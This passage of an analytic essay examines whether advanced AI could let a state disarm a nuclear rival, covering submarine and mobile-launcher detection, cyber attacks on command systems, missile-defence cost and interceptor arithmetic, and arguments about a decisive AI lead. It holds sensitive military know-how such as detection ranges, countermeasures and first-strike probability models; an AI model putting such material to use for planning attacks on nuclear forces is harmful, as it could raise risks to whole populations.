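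Whether these risks deter a leader depends on how that leader reads the table. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, calls it optimistic to think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. A leader who holds that optimistic view would find a 5% risk of losing a city prohibitive. A leader who believes in damage limitation might focus instead on the last column, where 98 of the 100 launchers are gone.

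### Submarines

A missile submarine is about 170 metres long and 13 metres across, and it disturbs the water as it moves. AI might help find one through sensor fusion, which means combining weak, noisy readings from many instruments into one picture. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy describes the most plausible version, in which machine learning would combine readings from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar used to look for faint wakes on the surface. Underwater drones would patrol continuously and add their own readings.

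*Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), by antisubmarine warfare specialist Tom Stefanick, is the most detailed public examination of methods for detecting submarines. It finds that most of them work only at close range or in good conditions.

| Method | What it can do | Cheap ways to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar towed by a ship | Hears a slow submarine at 1–6 km | Move slowly, play recordings of a submarine elsewhere |
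| Long sonar arrays on the seabed | Hear a slow submarine at 5–63 km | Jam the sound, attack the cables |
| Active sonar, in the Yellow Sea | Typically 3.5–5 km | Hear the pulse from farther away and avoid it |
| Magnetic sensors | About 1 km, though some claim 6 km for quantum sensors | Use decoys with a similar magnetic field |
| Satellite radar looking for wakes | Poor against slow, deep submarines or in strong wind | Stay slow and deep |
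| Lasers on satellites | Reach only the upper ocean, and not through cloud | Float objects of about the same width |

The passive sonar ranges come from a Chinese naval study of American equipment in the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 km wide and lies between Japanese islands. Even there, an attacker would need many arrays to track submarines reliably, and the open Atlantic and Pacific are vastly larger. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can also vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Detection can fail even at close range, as it apparently did when a British and a French nuclear submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

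Better software cannot eliminate false alarms. A system searching a large area has to decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether a faint signal is a submarine. If it makes a million decisions an hour and mistakes empty water for a submarine once in every 100,000, it reports ten imaginary submarines an hour. Making it less sensitive reduces false alarms but also causes it to miss more real submarines. AI can improve this trade-off, but only within the limits of the information in the data. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that, above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power.

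The search also takes longer than the size of the ocean suggests, because a moving submarine can wander into an area that the searcher has just covered. In the simplest model, if one complete sweep takes time T, the chance of having found a randomly moving submarine after time t is:

Chance of detection = 1 − e^(−t/T)

A 95% chance of finding a submarine takes about three times as long as one sweep, and a 99% chance takes more than four times as long. If the chances of finding each submarine are independent, a 95% chance of finding all ten requires about a 99.5% chance for each one, which takes 5.3 sweeps. The searcher must also keep track of the submarines it has already found while it looks for the rest.

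Underwater drones could reduce T if a state built enough of them. Most current drones lack the endurance to follow a nuclear submarine for weeks, and they would have to match its speed without making much noise. They also have to report what they find, and their signals can reveal their position. These are partly engineering problems, so fast AI-driven research would be most likely to weaken this part of Stefanick's case.

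Drones and sensors also help the defender, usually sooner than they help the attacker. China and Russia keep most of their missile submarines in bastions, protected waters near their own coasts. Clark and Walton of the Hudson Institute report that America's rivals have filled such waters with fixed and mobile sensors, backed by aircraft, ships and mine barriers. An American submarine hunting in a bastion must therefore find its target while the defenders search for it. If the hunter finds its target at an average rate a, and the defenders find the hunter at an average rate b, the defenders succeed first with probability b/(a + b). If their rate is three times the hunter's, that probability is 75%. More sensors raise the defenders' rate, and shore bases make sensors much easier to power, repair and connect.

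Russia has also advertised Surrogat, an underwater drone with a range of about 1,400 km that can imitate a submarine and lead hunters away. Nobody outside Russia can confirm how well it works, but a defender can cheaply record its own submarine and play the sound back somewhere else.

The Cold War is the best reason to doubt the usual claim that missile submarines are invulnerable. American attack submarines followed Soviet missile submarines for long periods, and David Jeremiah, a former commander of the American Pacific Fleet, later recalled that the navy could count them all and knew exactly where they were. This advantage depended on Soviet submarines being noisy and having to leave port through narrow passages, and Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain it.

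Claims of a new breakthrough deserve more caution. In 2025, Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* on a Chinese helicopter institute's study of an AI system that could make it almost impossible for submarines to survive a naval battle. Hunting a submarine in a battle is easier than finding one hiding in millions of square kilometres of ocean, because the hunter has a good idea where to look. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed quantum sensors, satellites, new acoustic methods and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and that the improvement is gradual. He considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

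### Mobile launchers

Missile launchers carried by trucks are easier for AI to find. Satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals already produce more data than human analysts can examine, and developers can train recognition software on photographs of launchers that governments display in parades. *AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the task as separating signal from noise, which machine learning does unusually well. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* describes a secret American effort to use AI to anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere.

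AI would probably help an attacker most by speeding up the search. Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher that can drive 40 km/h in any direction. If analysts take two hours to notice it and a missile takes another half hour to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 100 km, an area of about 31,400 square kilometres. If software notices it immediately, the launcher can move only during the half hour of flight, and the area shrinks 25-fold, to about 1,260 square kilometres. In most unclassified models, the attacker then covers the remaining area with nuclear warheads, so a smaller area lets the attacker target more launchers with the same arsenal.

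But 1,260 square kilometres is still too large an area for a single warhead to cover, and better image analysis cannot shorten the missile's flight. The attacker would have to fire from closer, use faster missiles or correct their course in flight. The defender can respond by driving faster, and at 80 km/h the area is four times as large. In practice, roads and terrain help the attacker by limiting where a heavy truck can go, but the crew can hide in tunnels and under bridges.

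Thomas MacDonald, a physicist who has worked on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, modelled how an attacker might combine several kinds of remote sensing, including radar satellites that can see through cloud. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* concludes that simple changes in how crews operate can keep launchers survivable today. Technical countermeasures, some of which states have already deployed, could keep them survivable into the near future. The options include stretching nets over roads and building dummy vehicles, as Lalwani explains in the 80,000 Hours interview. In a crisis, the defender could also attack satellites to open gaps in coverage and move its launchers through them, though this would be very provocative.

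MacDonald's conclusion is about the near future and assumes that crews take these precautions. If a state leaves most of its launchers in garrison to save money or avoid accidents, the attacker has only a few buildings to watch.

Communications may be a bigger weakness than the trucks that carry mobile missiles. A missile in a silo needs only a launch order, while a mobile crew also needs to know where, when and how to move. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) argues that cyber technology exploits this old problem and is radically improving attackers' ability to find mobile missiles. An attacker that can read movement orders does not have to search the countryside. The easiest defence is to send fewer orders. Crews could carry sealed lists of routes and choose among them at random, which even a superintelligent system could not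 predict.

AI-assisted targeting has been effective in recent wars, but a conventional campaign can succeed without destroying every target. According to The New Republic, AI-aided intelligence helped American forces destroy much of Iran's military command and severely damage its missile production. Severe damage to a nuclear power's arsenal might still leave dozens of missiles able to reach the attacker's cities.

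### Command and control

An attacker could try to block the order to use nuclear weapons instead of finding every weapon. AI could help it track mobile command posts, aim at command aircraft and attack early-warning satellites. Finding a deep bunker would help the attacker little, because hundreds of metres of rock protect it. Command aircraft lack that protection, but the curvature of the Earth limits how far away a ground radar can track them.

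Cyber attack is the most uncertain part. Official evaluations in 2026, including tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that leading AI models could carry out multi-step attacks on simulated computer networks, and that their cyber abilities were improving quickly. It is therefore reasonable to expect AI to find weaknesses in military software faster than human attackers have, but the evaluations do not show that AI could take over a nuclear command system.

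In a test, the model starts with some route into the network and can see whether its commands work. Parts of a nuclear network may have no outside connection and may run old or custom software that the attacker has never seen. An attacker might need a spy, a tampered component or a careless technician before its AI could do anything. A physical gap makes an attack harder and slower, but not impossible. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached control systems that were not connected to the internet.

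Winter-Levy adds that the attacker would probably have to stay inside the network for a long time, and that if the defender discovered the intrusion, it could look like the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker also cannot test its malware on the real system. It has to build a copy, which can be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret network.

Nuclear forces cannot isolate all their systems, because orders have to reach submarines and trucks by radio. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests protecting these messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. If both keep the table secret and use each code only once, an attacker cannot forge an order, however much computing power it has. The attacker could still jam the signal, so forces have good reason to use several frequencies and kinds of transmitter.

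Cutting communications would also work only temporarily, because the weapons would still exist and their owner could repair its network or send a messenger. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before contact returned. Britain's letters of last resort, and any system for automatic retaliation, are meant for such a loss of contact. A cyber attack is therefore more dangerous as part of a larger strike than by itself.

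### What more intelligence cannot supply

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes the strongest claim against using AI to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). As Fearon reports it, Geist argues that results in theoretical computer science show that combining sensor data well enough for a disarming strike is computationally intractable. There is too little information, and there are too many possible combinations, for any machine to finish the computation, perhaps even a quantum computer. The defender can make the computation harder still with decoys and other deceptions, which AI could help design.

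The number of possible matches grows quickly. If a satellite makes 20 detections in one pass and 20 in the next, there are 20 factorial ways to match them up, or about 2.4 billion billion, even if every vehicle appears both times. But tracking software can discard the implausible matches and often find a very good answer among the rest. Results showing that a problem is intractable usually apply to the hardest cases or to guaranteed solutions, and an attacker may face an easier case. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist.

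Geist's argument is stronger when combined with the 100-launcher calculation. A very good answer is enough for most military purposes, but a disarming strike needs an almost perfect one, and the defender can arrange its forces to make the problem harder. Lack of information is a firmer obstacle than lack of computing power. If a submarine's sound never rises above the noise at any sensor, no algorithm can recover it. The attacker would need better sensors or more of them, and whether it could get them depends on engineering and cost.

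Fearon mainly argues that an attacker would find it hard to be confident that a disarming strike would work. Nobody can rehearse the strike on the real target, so the attacker would have to rely on simulations based on assumptions about the enemy. A superintelligent system might produce better ones without anyone being able to tell that they were better. Lalwani makes the same point by asking whether the president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and whether he would bet the country on it.

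This argument is persuasive about the strike as a whole but less so about its parts. An attacker can test a new sensor on its own submarines, practise following foreign ones in peacetime, and track how often its predictions about launchers are right. Years of correct predictions could make a leader quite confident, but they would not reveal hidden weapons that never moved or decoys that the enemy had never used.

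Fearon thinks a planned attack outside a crisis is unlikely even if AI improves its chance of success, because few political goals would justify the risk. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. A leader might then accept odds that would look absurd in peacetime, because attacking could still seem better than waiting to be hit.

### Methods nobody has thought of

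The sceptics' weakest point is that they reason from known methods. Stefanick and Sanchez examine particular sensors, and MacDonald models particular satellites. Their conclusions could be right about all of these and still miss an effective method that no one has thought of yet. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard read his remarks and worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction.

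Defence analysts also have a poor record of forecasting technology. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argues that the United States had underestimated the speed of military technology for more than a decade. North Korea built a hydrogen bomb, and shrank its warheads to fit mobile missiles, sooner than most American groups expected. But other countries already had these technologies, so this is better evidence that experts misjudge timing than that they misjudge what is physically possible.

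The possibility that AI will speed up research is a serious problem for the sceptics, even without any new physics. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond, and Sanchez speaks of coming decades. Both forecasts depend on research continuing at roughly its usual pace. If AI did twenty years of research in two, the dates could be wrong even if the forecasts are right about the technology. Pimpale makes a similar argument in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, saying that AI-assisted research could make it practical to design and deploy the forces for a disarming strike.

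Fearon compares the more extreme versions of this objection to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go. If the defender disconnects its command network, someone can suppose that AI will brainwash the officers who run it. Fearon answers that if AI can do that, nuclear weapons may not even be among the five biggest problems. If AI could have any power consistent with physics, he argues, there would be infinitely many threats and no way to prepare for them. The only sensible policy would be to destroy all advanced AI research everywhere. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

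He is right that this makes planning impossible, but a possibility does not become unlikely because it is hard to analyse. Even an unknown method of finding a submarine has to use some physical trace the submarine leaves. That trace must reach a sensor, stand out from natural noise and differ from whatever a decoy produces. The attacker must also measure it often enough to keep up with a moving target. These requirements rule out many methods, but not one that uses a trace nobody has yet thought to measure.

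A secret detection method would also defeat some of the sceptics' favourite countermeasures. A loudspeaker playing submarine noises will not fool a sensor that detects something other than sound, and the defender will not build a better decoy if it does not know that the sensor exists. Other precautions work even if the defender does not know about the sensor. Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries worried about transparent oceans could put missile submarines in large lakes such as Baikal or Superior, out of reach of enemy antisubmarine forces. They could also hide weapons on the seabed or inside the rival's territory, though this would risk accidents and theft.

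The most useful general protection is to have several kinds of weapon, because a breakthrough in detecting submarines would not reveal missile trucks hidden in a forest. To disarm Russia or China, an attacker would need several breakthroughs at about the same time, or one that worked against every kind of weapon. Britain, which keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, could lose its deterrent to a single breakthrough. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, note that new technology could also help defenders by improving deception, communications and warning of attack. A threatened state could use these improvements to recover if it learned about the breakthrough in time.

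An unforeseen method is therefore more likely to succeed partially than completely. It might let an attacker destroy nearly all of a large arsenal, or all of a small one that relies on a single hiding place. Against a large arsenal, the attacker would still need a missile defence good enough to stop the last few missiles after launch.

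## Whether AI could make missile defence work

A missile defence would have about half an hour to stop the missiles that survived a first strike. The United States has spent more than $400 billion on missile defence since 1957. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a review by physicists and engineers, no system has yet proved effective against a realistic attack with intercontinental missiles. The review covers only North Korean missiles, which are fewer and simpler than Russia's or China's.

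### Three chances to stop a missile

A long-range missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. During this boost phase the missile is bright and still in one piece, so it makes a good target, but the interceptor has to be nearby already. An interceptor fired from land, a ship or an aircraft usually has to start within about 500 km of the point where it will hit the missile, and launch less than a minute after sensors detect the missile. Silos deep inside Russia or China are too far from anywhere the defender could safely fire from, so the defender would need enough interceptors in orbit that some were always overhead. A hit may also leave the warhead intact, and it could then fall on another country along its route.

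The midcourse phase gives the defender the most time, because the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. But space has no air to slow light objects, so a foil-coated balloon follows the same path as a warhead. The attacker can release many balloons and hide the warhead inside one. America's main homeland defence works in this phase, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Its operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead, so one warhead and ten convincing balloons could use up the whole stock.

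These interceptors have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests. If each shot had a 55% chance of success and the shots were independent, at least one of four would hit 96% of the time. But four interceptors that share a design flaw, or that all aim at the same decoy balloon, would do no better than one. The tests were also scripted, and as of 2021 none had included realistic decoys.

In the terminal phase, the warhead falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute. Air resistance strips away light decoys, but only in about the last ten seconds. Interceptors therefore have to be close to what they protect, so they can defend a city or a command post but not a continent.

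Israel's missile defence successes are a poor guide to how well a defence would work against intercontinental missiles. Its Iron Dome system stops short-range rockets that travel at about 1 km per second, while an intercontinental warhead travels at more than 7. A closer comparison is Iran's attack of April 2024, when Israel and its partners had advance warning and probably stopped 60% to 80% of the medium-range ballistic missiles that did not fail on their own. That was a good result against conventional explosives, but if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads to cities, the 20% to 40% that got through would have been catastrophic.

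### What AI could improve

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy suggests that AI could predict a missile's path, speed up the decision to fire, tell warheads from decoys and help design lighter interceptors. Speed matters most in the boost phase. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculated how many interceptors a defender must keep in orbit so that one is within reach of every missile in an attack. Their model works out as roughly:

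Interceptors in orbit = n × A / (π × (v × t + r)²)

Here n is the number of missiles launched together, A is the area of the Earth's surface that the satellites cover, v is the interceptor's speed and r is the radius of the launch area. The time available for the interceptor's flight, t, is the missile's burn time minus the "release time", in which the defender detects the launch, works out the missile's course and gives the order. Because t is squared, halving it nearly quadruples the number of interceptors. For interceptors that fly at 4 km per second, the model gives these numbers:

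| Release time | Four North Korean missiles that burn for 100 seconds | 110 Chinese missiles that burn for 190 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 9,141 | 33,007 |
| 30 seconds | 5,646 | 27,319 |
| 15 seconds | 3,830 | 22,985 |

Lair and colleagues chose the hypothetical North Korean missile to show how much burn time matters. Cutting the release time from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce the number of interceptors needed by 58% in the North Korean case and 30% in the Chinese one.

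Faster software could achieve only part of that saving. In the American Physical Society's timeline for a solid-fuel missile, sensors take 30 seconds to detect the launch with confidence, partly because the missile first has to climb above any cloud. Computing its course takes another 15 seconds. Releasing an interceptor 15 seconds after launch would require much better sensors as well as faster computers, and it would leave no time for a human decision. Lair and colleagues warn that such a system might fire at a peaceful space launch.

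The attacker can also change its missiles. If China replaced its silo missiles with ones that burned for 100 seconds, the defence would need about 90,000 interceptors by the formula, even with a 15-second release. That is almost three times as many as the slowest release requires against China's current missiles. The new missiles would carry less and take years to develop, but they would more than cancel the gain from faster decisions.

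AI's value against decoys is harder to judge. Machine learning could combine radar and infrared readings to find small differences in how objects wobble or cool, and a balloon containing a heavy warhead may well move differently from an empty one. The attacker can respond by varying the weight, shape and coating of every object, so that an unusual reading no longer identifies the warhead. The software must also be trained on examples of decoys, which rivals have good reason to hide. Winter-Levy notes that rivals could also stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the training data.

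An attacker willing to use nuclear weapons in space could blind the sensors instead. A one-megaton explosion 400 km up would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 km wide, which would make it hard for radars to track warheads behind it. AI could help the defender switch to other sensors, but it could not restore the signals the cloud had absorbed.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a national missile defence that would include interceptors in orbit. He soon named it Golden Dome. Harrison's *Golden Dome is a Trillion Dollar Gambit* (2025) recounts that Trump said it would be "very close to 100 percent" effective and would take about three years and $175 billion to build. The programme's director has since raised the estimate to $185 billion over ten years, according to The Fiscal Times' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ Could Cost $1.2 Trillion* (2026).

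Independent estimates are much higher. In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office put the cost of a system that matched Trump's order at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reported that this would pay for several layers of defence, including 7,800 orbiting interceptors that could engage only ten missiles at once. Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) quotes the budget office as saying that the system "would not be an impenetrable shield" against a large Russian or Chinese attack.

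Part of the gap comes from uncertainty about what the government intends to build. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said his critics are "not estimating what I'm building", according to the Reagan Foundation's *The End of Sanctuary*, but he has not published the design. In September 2026, Lair and colleagues still had to model the orbiting interceptors from public information. By May of that year, Congress had approved roughly $24 billion, and the White House wanted another $15 billion a year for five years. Trump promised a fully operational system before his term ends in January 2029. That date looks implausible for anything like the system the budget office priced.

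In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy mentions a plan to spend around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles. The closest published figure is Harrison's $3.6 trillion, from an American Enterprise Institute report quoted by the Association of Air Force Missileers. But Harrison's figure is for the most robust shield he considered, against every kind of air and missile attack and not just North Korea's. Even that system would fall short of complete protection, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Golden Dome Fact Sheet* (2026).

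The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* states that the United States would need more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18, a solid-fuel missile. The American Physical Society calculated a minimum of 1,600, but only to put one interceptor within reach of one missile, with no time to decide whether to fire. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision raises the minimum to 3,600. Neither number allows for countermeasures or interceptors that miss, and neither system would protect Alaska or the northernmost American cities. Against ten such missiles launched together, the numbers rise to about 16,000 and 36,000.

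### The price of one more warhead

The cost-exchange ratio is the defender's cost of stopping one more warhead divided by the attacker's cost of adding it. If the ratio is above one, an attacker as rich as the defender can afford to overwhelm the defence.

The American Physical Society puts the cost ratio for orbiting interceptors at about 1,000 to one. It assumes that an extra missile costs about $20 million, based on the American Minuteman III, and uses 2012 launch prices, which have since fallen steeply. Lair and colleagues use a current launch price and a deliberately low price for each interceptor. With a 30-second release, their defence against China's 110 missiles costs $118 billion, or about $1.07 billion per missile. At $20 million per missile, the ratio is about 50 to one. The $20 million excludes the warhead and silo, so the true ratio is probably lower. But about a fifth of the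 satellites would fall out of orbit or fail each year, and replacing them would cost $23.5 billion a year.

Automated factories would change this ratio only if they helped one side more than the other. The table starts from the 50-to-one estimate and uses invented cost reductions.

| Who has automated factories | Defender's cost per extra missile | Attacker's cost per extra missile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
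| Neither side | $1.07 billion | $20 million | About 50 to 1 |
| Both, with costs down tenfold | $107 million | $2 million | About 50 to 1 |
| Only the defender, with costs down tenfold | $107 million | $20 million | About 5 to 1 |
| Only the defender, with costs down a hundredfold | $10.7 million | $20 million | About 1 to 2 |

If both sides have the factories, the attacker keeps its advantage and both can build far more. That could make a war worse even if the defence still stopped the same share of missiles. A defence that stops 90% of missiles lets 10 through when 100 are launched and 100 through when 1,000 are launched.

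If only the defender has them, the attacker could lose its advantage well before the ratio falls to one. At five to one, the United States, whose economy is fifteen times the size of Russia's, could win by spending the same share of its income as Russia does. Pimpale's view that cost has protected deterrence more than physics has is most persuasive in this case. But the whole supply chain would have to become cheaper. Lair and colleagues estimate that launch makes up about 70% of the cost of each satellite, so producing the interceptors for free would cut the total by only about 30%.

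The attacker would also have cheaper options than matching each interceptor with a new nuclear missile. It could launch rockets without warheads, which the defender would have to treat as armed, or destroy some of the satellites to open a gap in the defence. The attacker may be limited by nuclear material rather than money. By some estimates, North Korea can produce enough for only three to seven weapons a year, however many missiles it can build.

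### A shield behind a first strike

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that a defence used after a first strike would only have to "mop up" the surviving missiles.

In the earlier example, a first strike had a 98% chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, and so a 13% chance of destroying them all. Suppose each launcher carries one missile with one warhead, and a defence stops 90% of the missiles that survive. Each launcher then has a 2% chance of surviving and its missile a 10% chance of getting through, or 0.2% overall. The chance that no warhead lands is:

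0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

| Share of missiles the defence stops | Chance that nothing lands after the first strike | Chance that nothing lands if all 100 missiles launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 0% |
| 50% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 82% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 98% | 37% |

The 90% defence is almost worthless against all 100 missiles, since ten would get through on average. But if the country with the defence strikes first, the defence raises its chance of escaping retaliation from 13% to 82%. A government that calls its partial shield purely defensive may be sincere, but its rivals also have to consider how the shield would perform after a first strike. Countries with small arsenals have the most to fear, because the same strike and defence against ten launchers would leave a 98% chance that nothing lands.

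No existing system comes close to stopping 90% of intercontinental missiles under realistic conditions. In principle, a boost-phase layer that stopped half the missiles and a midcourse layer that stopped 80% of the rest would together stop 90%. If decoys defeated the midcourse layer, the total would fall to 50%. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the whole defence stops nothing, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation falls from 82% to 68%.

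Submarines remain the larger problem for the attacker. Suppose one survives with twelve single-warhead missiles. The chance that at least one gets through the 90% defence is:

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

To reduce that chance to 5%, the defence would have to stop each missile with about 99.6% reliability. If the submarine survived along with whatever was left of the 100 launchers, the attacker's chance of escaping all retaliation would fall from 82% to 23%. An American submarine carries eighty to a hundred warheads, and even with eighty, about eight would land on average. A first strike combined with a missile shield therefore most threatens a country whose submarines are few, noisy or in port.

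### Delivery without missiles

Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear weapon that arrived by another route. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly carry a nuclear warhead thousands of miles. President Putin announced it as one of several weapons meant to counter American missile defences. At an assumed 100 km/h, it would need more than three days to cross 8,000 km of ocean. That is too slow for a surprise attack on an enemy's missiles, but Russia could still use it to retaliate against a port city. Such a slow weapon could even make deterrence more stable, provided its owner could keep control of it for days at a time.

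States could also launch smaller undersea vehicles from submarines near an enemy's coast. The defender would have some advantages, since it can fill its own harbours and coastal waters with sensors. But it would need a separate defence against these vehicles, because interceptors in space could not stop them.

Smuggled or pre-placed devices would be more dangerous for everyone, including their owner. Ukraine used this method with conventional weapons, which it smuggled deep into Russia to attack airfields. A government that did the same with nuclear weapons would have to trust a few people abroad with them, perhaps for years. Discovery in peacetime could start the war that the weapons were meant to prevent. The threat would deter an enemy only if the enemy believed it, but giving evidence of it would invite a search. If one of the weapons exploded, no missile track would show who sent it,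 so the victim might retaliate against the wrong country.

### How rivals respond to a shield

People have long feared that a missile shield would tempt its owner to strike first. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted each to a small number of interceptors and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation argues for the opposite policy. He says that accepting mutual vulnerability no longer makes sense, because any two of the three largest nuclear powers could combine to gain first-strike superiority over the third. This is a serious problem for American planners, but a shield strong enough to protect the United States from Russia and China together would look even more threatening to either of them alone.

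A limited missile defence can also make war less likely. It might stop a single missile launched by accident, or discourage a small attack intended to force concessions. A leader who trusted it would have less reason to launch missiles in response to an uncertain warning.

The rival, by contrast, would have more reason to launch early. In the 100-launcher example without a defence, a government that waited until the attack was over would still have two missiles on average, enough to destroy two cities. Against the 90% defence, it would land an average of 0.2 warheads if it waited and ten if it launched everything on warning. The rival could reasonably decide to put its missiles on higher alert or let lower-ranking officers fire them. It could also plan to begin its attack with nuclear explosions in space to blind the defender's radars, which would make a conventional crisis more likely to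 turn nuclear.

Other responses take longer but are already under way. The Washington Times (2025) reported an American intelligence forecast that China's hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre to avoid interceptors, would increase from 600 to as many as 4,000 by 2035. Russia aimed to reach 1,000.

These reactions do not depend on the shield working. The American Physical Society notes that a defence against nuclear missiles protects decisively only when it is nearly perfect, but affects the arms race immediately. The constellation would also be easiest to attack or sabotage while it was small, which would give a threatened state another reason to act early.

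## Whether a single AI leader would end nuclear risk

A country that could destroy most of a rival's nuclear weapons and intercept the rest might seem to have little to fear from nuclear war. Some writers conclude that the danger would end if one country were so far ahead that no rival could resist or punish it.

The argument that a single AI leader would end nuclear risk has five steps. First, one side gains a large lead in AI. Second, that lead speeds up its military research and production. Third, its rivals cannot restore their deterrents in time. Fourth, the leader takes control of every nuclear force, either by destroying the other arsenals or by making their owners give them up. Fifth, no second nuclear power is left to fight.

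All five steps have to hold for the argument to succeed, and takeoff speed affects most of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast takeoff has a 30% chance of happening, and that each step, if the earlier ones hold, has a 90% chance of holding in a fast takeoff and a 50% chance in a slower one. The whole argument then succeeds 59% of the time in the fast case and 3% in the slow one, or about 20% overall. Someone who ignored takeoff speed and gave each step its average chance of 62% would get only 9%. People who agree about nuclear weapons can therefore disagree sharply about a decisive leader if they expect AI to progress at different speeds.

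### Dominance with and without nuclear deterrence

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technology and other strengths sufficient for "complete world domination". An actor that used this advantage successfully could form what he calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. That authority could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or an AI system. A state could have a decisive advantage without forming a singleton, because it might choose not to use the advantage or might lose it too soon.

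Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a strategic monopoly, which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance". A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, perhaps with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. Subnuclear dominance could be more dangerous for everyone than a monopoly, because the weaker state would still have its nuclear weapons but would have lost most of its other ways to defend itself.

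Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison fits a strategic monopoly, but it is misleading about a smaller lead, because a nuclear-armed rival could still destroy the leader's cities, which the Aztecs could not do to Spain.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for seeking a decisive lead. He expects superintelligence to give a military advantage perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. Dictators could use it to conquer the world, and rogue states could use it to threaten annihilation. He also thinks every month of lead matters for safety, because democratic and authoritarian rivals in a tight race would both abandon caution. The researcher Carl Shulman made a related point to 80,000 Hours. He said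 that when AI becomes able to undermine nuclear deterrence, giving developers two years rather than two months for some of the safety work could make an enormous difference.

This is a good argument for having time to spare, but a longer lead also gives rivals more to fear. A government that expects to be two years behind has a much stronger reason to consider sabotage or war than one that expects to be two months behind and can hope to catch up before anyone builds new weapons. A comfortable lead could therefore reduce the risk of an AI accident while raising the risk of a nuclear crisis.

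### From a lead in AI to better weapons

The main reason to expect an AI lead to become a military lead is that AI could do so much research. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman describes going from millions of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs to the equivalent of billions and trillions. He would be surprised if such a large change left the rest of the world much as it was.

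In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) give examples of how far AI has already upset forecasts of scientific progress. All three work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Researchers using traditional methods found about 2,500 new stable inorganic materials a year. AI helped them find nearly 400,000, about 160 years' worth. For the most complex proteins, the accuracy of predicted structures rose only from about 14% to 32% between 1994 and 2016. At that pace, predictions would have matched the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold in the 2070s.

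Generous and colleagues expect AI to change the economics of research most where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A team of experts might spend a million dollars developing one long-shot idea for breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, which would be worthwhile even if each idea had a tiny chance of success. Generous and colleagues put new methods for identifying undersea vehicles in the same class, which is worrying because missile submarines depend on staying hidden. A complete disarming strike is a different kind of problem, because nobody can test one without starting a nuclear war.

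AI's progress with materials and proteins is also a limited guide to what it could do for weapons, because designing an alloy on a computer is far from building a fleet of interceptors. As of late 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They add that this is little comfort, because any country that made one would try to keep it secret. The claim that AI leads to faster research is fairly well supported. Faster production depends much more on factories, robots and raw materials, and the evidence for it is thinner.

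### Windows of vulnerability

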